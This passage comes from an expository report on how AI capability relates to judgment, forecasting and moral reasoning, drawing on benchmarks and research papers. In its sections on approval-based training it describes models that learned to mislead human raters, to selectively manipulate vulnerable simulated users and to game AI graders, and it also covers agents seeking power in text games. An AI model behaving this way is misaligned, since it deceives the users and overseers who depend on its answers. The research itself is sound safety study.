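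The philosophers Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also dispute the criteria, arguing that many are too specific. MoReBench's instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet, but by Zhu and Lazar's count, 44 percent break this rule. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2.

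Some of this increase was inevitable because more general criteria are easier to meet. Language models also wrote the new standard that language models then met. But Zhu and Lazar also gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a case. Four older models with 3 to 8 billion parameters covered 81 to 86 percent of the points in the human criteria, and three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent. In open-ended answers to the same cases, the small models scored 54 to 58 percent and the leading models scored 68 to 72 percent. The small models seem to have known nearly as many moral considerations as the leading ones but used fewer of them in their answers. If so, tests of moral knowledge may soon stop distinguishing between models, while the ability to use that knowledge may still improve with capability.

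A much larger comparison, Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), found that moral judgments do change with model size. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, on scenarios from the Moral Machine. This online experiment collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the age, number and social status of the people at risk. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed a model's choices, then calculated the overall distance D between the model's nine numbers and the human averages.

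The distance shrank as the number of parameters S grew, roughly in proportion to S^−0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 percent closer to human judgments, and halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially among smaller models. Release date made no difference once Takemoto accounted for size.

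Takemoto's result doesn't directly contradict MoReBench, because the Moral Machine measures agreement with average human choices and MoReBench measures the written reasoning behind a choice. A model could come closer to the human average by copying people's prejudices about social status, which wouldn't make it a better moral advisor. But his sample was five times larger and covered a far wider range of model sizes, so it was much more likely to reveal a relationship with capability. His result and the ETHICS result make it hard to maintain that moral judgment in general is independent of capability, though it's still unclear whether the quality of moral reasoning is.

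### Why capable models can score low on manipulation

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. Most of the tests used another language model as the target, which let the researchers include forms of manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. They found eight of the tests reliable and compared each with a general capability score based on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

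| Test | Task | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Persuade a listener to accept a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify one of two arguments | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick a listener into saying a codeword | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
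| MakeMePay | Con a listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of a falsehood | −0.57 |

More capable models were mostly better at honest persuasion, but they scored lower at convincing a listener of something false, mainly because they declined more often, sometimes indirectly. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64 percent of its answers. When it supported the claim, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that supported the false claim, more capable models ranked higher.

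The minister's staff would have the same trouble interpreting system D's score of 15. Among these 15 models, skill at lying when told to appears to rise with capability, and developers have trained some of the most capable models not to use it. As with GPT-5.2 in the conspiracy experiments, a low score reflects how the model behaves as released, not what it could do after retraining.

Other tests that mix ability with disposition give inconsistent results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of a model's general quality. *CogManip* (2026), which scored manipulation across 1,000 scenarios, found that stronger models tended to be more manipulative. GPT-5.4 was an exception, possibly because of its post-training.

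Some of these correlations also depend heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment of −0.45 across 21 models and −0.16 across an expanded sample of 40, although the change could have been due to chance. The choice of test matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai et al., 2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability consistently ranked models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept often did not.

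### What correlations can't show about training

Even a large, careful comparison of existing models couldn't show whether developers could separate the abilities if they tried. Epoch AI explains that benchmark scores would look much the same in two different worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

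Suppose a company's last three models scored 50, 60 and 70 on forecasting, and 40, 50 and 60 on deception. The scores are perfectly correlated, which could be because practice at forecasting improved deception or because the company trained each model on both. If the company now trains only on forecasting and the forecasting score rises to 80, the deception score should rise to about 70 under the first explanation and stay at 60 under the second. The company can't predict which will happen from the earlier scores, because they fit both explanations.

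There is some evidence that the general factor partly reflects how companies build models. In Zhu's analysis, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models have better data, better methods and usually more computing power, which can raise many abilities at once even if none depends on the others. Krakauer points out that models also learn from largely the same text. Epoch AI regards Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although they might buy that data even if its benefits spread widely.

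Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for six organizations with at least four models each. Correlations between capability and safety were positive in some organizations, negative in others, and near zero on average. But a company changes many things between models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any single change. Low correlations can also mislead, as the refusals in the False Claim test showed.

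Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers haven't trained for, to see whether performance still rises with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the developers trained for. The ministry's engineers wouldn't have this problem if they trained a system on forecasts alone, because they would choose the data themselves.

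## How training rewards decide which abilities advance

If the ministry's engineers trained a system only to forecast, they could check its forecasts of past negotiations against what happened. They would have no such record for checking whether its advice was wise. According to one argument about AI progress, this difference matters most. Developers can train hardest on whatever they can check easily, so abilities that are easy to check advance faster, and many of the abilities that improve judgment are not easy to check.

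### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether her victory would eventually help create the society he wants, which nobody can learn by trial and error. Christiano credits Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, with the contrast between persuading someone and helping them find the truth.

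Other goals come in similar pairs. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime, and a company can raise its customers' reported satisfaction without improving their lives. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the existing gap between the easy goal and the real one, because it lets people try a great many strategies. He feared that powerful institutions would end up meeting their targets by manipulating the public.

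*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes this as a form of differential progress and points out that the argument needs easy goals to have a much larger advantage with machine learning than they already have with people and institutions. If the advantage grew only slightly, the courts and newspapers that now catch companies gaming their targets might still cope. The critic doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't consider any of the objections decisive.

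By 2026 a more specific version of the argument held that AI systems had sped up mathematics and coding far more than philosophy, long-range strategy or economics, even though they now think faster than people and know more than any one person. Training gets a quick, reliable signal in mathematics and coding but not in the other fields. It can also get such a signal for manipulation, because users react within seconds. The earlier political experiments fit this pattern, since the researchers could measure how far an opinion had moved as soon as each conversation ended, and they trained their predictor on thousands of those measurements.

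### How a checker trains a model

Developers train models on mathematics and code largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose they have a large set of problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to one of them, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, giving a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. One common version of the method then gives each solution an "advantage":

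A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

This comes to +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. The developers adjust the model's weights so that the words in the right solutions become more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Then they move on to the next problem.

Nobody has to explain good reasoning to the model, which finds it by trial and error. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. The program also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. But each check takes very little computation, so the developers can run millions of them.

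The minister can't train an advisor this way to judge whether a treaty will last. She gets one answer, five years later, and can't learn what would have happened under the other three offers.

### When approval stands in for truth

Where no program can check the answers, developers often ask people to rate them. In the usual method, raters see two answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from their choices to give every answer a score s, such that

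P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of comparisons between the two. The developers then train the language model to get high scores, which replace the program's 1 or 0. But the scores predict what raters will like, and raters sometimes like wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly. Raters approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Training could improve it in two ways (the numbers are invented):

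| Version of the model | Correct answers | Wrong answers that raters approve | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| More knowledgeable | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| More convincing when wrong | 60% | 60% | 78% |

A training process that rewards approval will favor a convincing version of a model over a knowledgeable one, even if no developer or rater wants to be fooled.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used ordinary methods based on human approval to train language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct. People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages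 and 18.3 points for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests a person was likely to try.

Those raters were short of time, and the models are now old. More careful raters would catch more mistakes, but developers need too many ratings to investigate each answer at length. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so checking an average conversation would not have revealed the problem.

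If an AI system replaces the human rater, the same problem may recur. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is the kind of result to expect if the feedback argument is right.

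### Forecasts and their answers

Forecasting is unusual among the abilities that improve judgment, because the world eventually supplies the answer. Developers can use the squared error from the bank example, with a minus sign so that a smaller error earns a larger reward. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected reward is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the forecast p is 2(q − p), where q is the chance the forecaster believes, so the expected reward is highest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the chance it believes, at least when the forecast can't affect the event. Past events meet this condition because no forecast can change them.

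The signal is still much noisier than in mathematics. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90 percent will score better than one who says 70 percent whenever it happens, which is most of the time. Developers would need about 84 such questions before the lead of the forecaster who said 70 percent reached two standard errors. They can easily find 84 questions about next week's news, but not 84 comparable border treaties signed at least five years ago.

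Even so, AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people on short-range questions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The bots' score against the professionals is zero if the teams are equally accurate and negative if the bots do worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

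| Tournament | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depends on choosing the best bots.

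Other comparisons show similar progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. By July 2026, when Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system had come third. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September. On another benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

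Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that models haven't matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites a large lead for the Metaculus professionals, which the 2026 scores no longer support. Its better objection is that tournament questions are short-term, so the results may not carry over to the longer-term forecasts that governments need.

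It is also unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from training on resolved questions. The gap widened slightly for a year, then nearly closed. General improvements in the models or better scaffolds may explain the change. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered 39 developers, concludes that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. The tournaments are good evidence that this kind of judgment can improve quickly, but weaker evidence about why it improved.

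### Judging research without an answer

Research judgment allows a closer comparison, because some of it gets quick feedback and some gets none. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part with feedback. A model had to choose experiments on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and interpret the results. The model couldn't write the code. The same separate AI system carried out the experiments in every run and reported what happened, so programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip.

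At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

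In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgment without feedback by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody had carried out the research, and the answers to many safety questions can't be checked because the questions concern AI systems that don't exist yet. The researchers therefore compared the models' choices with experts' preferences.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, little more than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68 percent for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only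 those judgments, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another expert would agree with the judgments on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 percent of the pairs. Most of the others were close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of agentic work.

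With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The experts' schedule supports this doubt, since they had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. The models may also have learned a habit that hurt their scores. Each proposal answered a question, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. Rewarding models for following prompts closely could produce this habit.

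Jaffe and Sherburn's models could try an experiment, see the result and try again, while those in the other test had one chance to agree with a stranger. The difference in results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it does suggest that "research judgment" is made up of several abilities that don't all improve together. The part with quick feedback is also the part that speeds up AI development. In one forecasting model, roughly substituting Jaffe and Sherburn's trend moves the median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

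*IdeaTaste* (2026) found another uneven pattern in more than 90,000 research proposals by six models. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but seldom the specific approaches those researchers went on to pursue. In a blind expert review, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Readers can judge presentation immediately, without the months it takes to test whether a proposal succeeds.

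Safety research shows the same division. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls problems like these "number-go-up tasks" and hopes that automating them will free people to work on the rest. People would still have to decide which numbers matter and judge whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

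Abilities without a checker still advance. Larger models came closer to average human choices in the Moral Machine scenarios, even though those dilemmas have no answer key. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 percent on the research proposals when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning skills it may have learned elsewhere could be helping. The evidence that abilities without a checker advance more slowly is clearer than the evidence that they stop advancing.

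### Do Finnveden's four differences hold up?

We can use these results to test the four reasons Finnveden gave in the Forethought essay why understanding the world might advance separately from building technology: building has better feedback, more precise mathematical models, more specialized parts and less political bias. He counts forecasting, strategy, policy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, robotics, AI research and biological research as building.

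Feedback is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't separate understanding from building very well. Short-range forecasting is a form of understanding, and it has improved about as much as anything in the tests of research judgment. Choosing a research direction is part of building, and models do it badly when nobody can check the choice. Feedback on some technologies is also slow. A chemist may know within a day whether a new coating sticks, but wait thirty years to learn whether it causes cancer.

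Precise mathematical models help engineers partly because they provide feedback on a bridge, through simulation, before anyone builds it. AI systems don't seem to need such a model if they get feedback in some other way. For example, bots have become competitive at forecasting events like the next Nepali election, which no equation predicts.

Specialization is harder to assess. Finnveden thinks that understanding relies more on combining messy information from many fields, and models struggle with some messy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index. But forecasting the news also requires messy information from many fields. Models may struggle with office work not only because its inputs are messy,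 but also because its quality is hard to score.

Politics can distort the training signal. If raters reward advice that flatters their party, a model trained on their approval will learn the party's errors. Forecasting questions avoid much of this, since a vote passes or fails regardless of what the rater hoped. But experts also disagree for reasons unrelated to party politics. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21 percent from different views about how to weigh a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty. Removing political bias would not resolve these disagreements. Some technology is also intensely political, as arguments about vaccines and nuclear power show.

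Mathematical models, specialization and freedom from politics therefore seem to matter largely because they make answers easier to check. Finnveden's division is a useful rough guide, but a developer could better predict which ability will advance fastest by asking how soon and how reliably someone could tell a good answer from a bad one. That test groups the forecast about the rival's reply next week with coding, and the question of whether peace is worth the loss of a border district with philosophy.

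### Supplying the missing signal

If some abilities lag because they lack a training signal, developers could try to create one. For forecasting, Finnveden suggests having some AI systems write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others answer them, and others read the paper and record what happened. This could produce enough data for a model to learn rules of thumb that it couldn't put into words. For forecasts of one to twelve months, he expects too little data for that, but enough to find out which kinds of reasoning work. For forecasts beyond a year, he expects almost no recent outcomes to learn from, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what worked over shorter periods.

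Developers could use past events to grade more long-range forecasts. A model trained only on text more than thirty years old could make thirty-year forecasts that could be graded immediately. This is difficult, because developers would have to date a huge amount of text and then train a capable model on only the old part. A newspaper may also have updated an old article with later information, which would give away the answer. For very long periods there may be too little old text, and if modern AI systems wrote more, that text might include information about later events.

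This training would increase power along with judgment. Adding a search loop turns a better forecaster into a better planner, whoever is using it. Training on outcomes also doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the system has learned. Finnveden describes an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world. If its developers saw only a list of prices, they could get rich without becoming any wiser.

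Experts can rate answers to questions that events never settle, but this takes a lot of their time. In the proposal experiment, researchers spent about 90 hours on scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable comparisons. The experts would also have to agree, and in this experiment they often didn't. Written rubrics, like the criteria philosophers wrote for MoReBench, make each judgment easier to repeat, but a model can learn to mention everything in the rubric without weighing it well.

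Models may learn the experts' habits instead of their judgment. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, some models improved, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Better labels might fix this, but a model that could then recognize promising safety research would probably also help a company choose promising research on more powerful AI, because both require predicting which experiments will be informative.

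A third approach, scalable oversight, aims to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. An AI system might break its case for the fourth offer into steps short enough for the minister's staff to check. The staff would then check a random sample. If the system couldn't predict which steps they would check, it would risk getting caught whenever it included a false one. Finnveden thinks such methods would help most where feedback is poor, and would let people distrust claims that nobody can support. He would test them on medium-range forecasts, whose outcomes eventually become known. One team would try to help people forecast well, while another would try to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people noticed.

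Even this doesn't favor judgment alone. Finnveden says scalable oversight would let people draw out stronger abilities "towards arbitrary goals", and a minister planning an invasion could use it to check her plan. The misleading team would also have to build a skilled deceiver. If developers measured only whether people ended up agreeing, and not whether they were right, they would again be training on approval.

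People learn to reason about philosophy and strategy from far fewer examples than AI systems need. If developers made AI learn as efficiently as people do, the same improvement would apply to weapons research and manipulation, and might speed up AI development as a whole. Finnveden hopes this won't be necessary. He expects models to pick up a fair amount of understanding from their initial training on text, so part of the work would be getting them to use what they already know. That would help people make better decisions without adding as much to what the systems could do, though he isn't fully confident of this.

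## Moral reasoning and moral conduct

Skill at moral reasoning could restrain a cunning system, leave its conduct unchanged, or give it better excuses. If the ministry's engineers found a good way to train moral reasoning, the minister's system could explain why planting the false rumor would be wrong, but it might still write the rumor when she asked.

### Why moral skill might help, do nothing or do harm

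One argument for restraint starts from self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a version in which each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. In a single round, a player scores more by refusing to cooperate, or "defecting", whatever the other player does.

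Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose every round has a 99 percent chance of leading to another, so that a game lasts 100 rounds on average, and one player stops cooperating for good once the other defects. The other player can expect 500 points from always cooperating, at 5 points a round. Defecting from the start would earn an average of 304, with 7 points in the first round and 3 in each of the other 99. With these payoffs, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least (7 − 5)/(7 − 3), or one half. Smarter agents should be better at working this out, so they should cooperate more.

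Self-interest favors cooperation only while the future matters. It also favors defecting in the last round, or against someone too weak to retaliate. A more ambitious argument borrows from Aristotle, who thought that wickedness leaves people mistaken about what is worth pursuing. If wrongdoing always rests on such a mistake, better moral reasoning might correct it.

The usual reply is that people can understand morality without being moved by it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. A con artist knows that fraud is wrong, and uses what he knows about honesty to seem honest. A language model could learn ethics the way a scholar can learn the rules of a religion she doesn't practice.

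Moral skill could even make conduct worse. If the minister had already decided to use the rumor, a skilled advisor could tell her that a treaty would save lives, that the rival has lied too, and that leaders owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. Each point has some force, and a system that can draw on more moral considerations can more easily find a few that favor what its user already wants.

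### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures how agents behave when bad conduct pays. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Labels on the scenes record the player's points and achievements along with three kinds of conduct, which Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*:

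- Power adds up the player's physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other people's well-being.
- Violations are scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule, such as those against deception, stealing and killing. There are 13 types.
- Disutility counts the scenes in which the player's action makes other characters worse off.

Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. On the three measures of conduct, an agent that picks actions at random averages 100, and lower scores are better.

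| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Power | Violations | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained to earn points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2, a small language model | 12.8 | 101 | 104 | 98 |
| Llama 2, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 99 | 97 | 101 |

The agent trained by trial and error to earn points got about two and a half times as many as the random agent but committed 62 percent more violations. The artificial conscience, a method from the original paper, is a second model that estimates how harmful each action is. Training then lowers the value assigned to any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. The agent with the conscience kept 89 percent of the first agent's point gain over the random agent and avoided 91 percent of the extra violations. Most of the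 extra harm therefore seems to have occurred because the first agent's training didn't penalize it, since an agent could earn nearly as many points without it.

Adding ethics after training cost much more. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize each kind of bad conduct, then mixed a classifier's preferences with those of the finished agent:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

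If the agent would choose a lie 80 percent of the time and the classifier 10 percent of the time, an α of 0.5 makes the combined rate 45 percent. At that setting, average violations fell to 100, but the agents lost four fifths of their extra points. The comparison with the conscience isn't exact, because each of these agents avoided only one kind of bad conduct.

Telling Llama 2 to be ethical made little difference. The model committed slightly fewer violations but deceived people just as often. It also scored barely better than random choice, so its behavior is weak evidence about more capable models, which did more harm in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

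An earlier project had a similar result to the artificial conscience. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, a group that studies AI and ethics, reports that Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) used a language model's moral knowledge to reduce a game-playing agent's immoral behavior by 39 percent without hurting its performance. In both projects, the agents behaved better because engineers connected moral knowledge to the choice of actions, not simply because the agents understood more.

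### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Economic games test a language model's own choices more directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game in which four players each start with 100 points and either keep or contribute them. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four players. When a player contributes her 100 points, her own contribution returns only 50 points to her, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

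GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 33 percent of the time when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, playing 100 games with each:

| Ordinary model | Times it contributed | Reasoning model | Times it contributed |
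|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

The researchers did not prompt the models to maximize their own points. GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. It may have treated the game as a puzzle whose correct answer is the highest personal score. Claude's behavior barely changed when the researchers switched on its reasoning. This is the cleanest of the four comparisons because they changed nothing else, while the other pairs may differ in several ways.

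In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a similar game with 20 tokens per round. Players could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning setting increased, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

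The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of another round after each one. Selfish players should be able to sustain cooperation under these conditions. Yet showing the models more of the game's history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game pairs, and the decline was often smaller when the models didn't reason in writing.

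The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of the games. When given 80 past rounds, the trained model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points, and its general abilities did not suffer. But it may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation.

Newer reasoning models do better than older models in cooperation games. De Melo and colleagues had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. On average, the models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. In a control game where cooperating gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did, they cooperated every time. Older models had done so only about 60 percent of the time, which suggests that some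 of their selfish play came from misunderstanding the rules. The two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the improvement.

In the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate, the new models behaved differently from one another. Facing a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. As far as the control game could show, all three understood the incentives equally well, so it is hard to attribute the difference to reasoning skill.

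In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that 25 models playing 38 games differed little in their skill at coordination and strategic thinking but widely in how often they cooperated. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and was more closely related to which company developed the model than to the model's size or reasoning ability. Over successive generations, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative and Google's became much more so. The size of the gap in cooperation is uncertain because the leading models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other.

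Post-training can also reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training, with copies of each model playing one another. In a game about giving to others, the models gave about 54 percent of the time before post-training and about 10 percent after full post-training. But before post-training, they gave equally often whether the gift was worth a lot or a little to the others, so they may have been choosing almost at random. Post-training may have made the models respond to what they lost by giving, but not to what the group gained.

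Selfishness cannot explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, and the copies were instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as perfect play would have, compared with 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the rest of the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent.

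Yadav and colleagues conclude that some capable models withhold information they could share. A small bonus for sharing helped. But o3-mini dropped from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests, although the model had answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game. Its unhelpfulness seems to have depended on the situation and may not be a stable trait.

Cooperation is only a rough proxy for morality, since companies that fix prices are also cooperating. Still, these experiments fit the view that understanding alone doesn't determine conduct. Reasoning helps a model predict the outcome of each choice, and its training strongly influences which outcome it pursues.

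### Reasons and rationalizations

An advisor may give excellent moral reasons that did not produce its advice, and most tests cannot detect this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. The great majority used prepared scenarios that already highlight what matters morally, and many graded the verdict and paid little attention to the reasoning. Few tested "moral sensitivity", the survey's term for the ability to notice an ethical problem among a mass of other information. The minister would need an advisor with this ability if the only sign that her plan would cut off a village's water were a line in an annex on road closures.

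MINT Lab describes an experiment in which Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested the moral reasoning of AI models. On standard ethical scenarios, the models generally did better than people with no special training. But when the researchers mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. A model can therefore look morally skilled because the person who wrote the test has already picked out the important facts.

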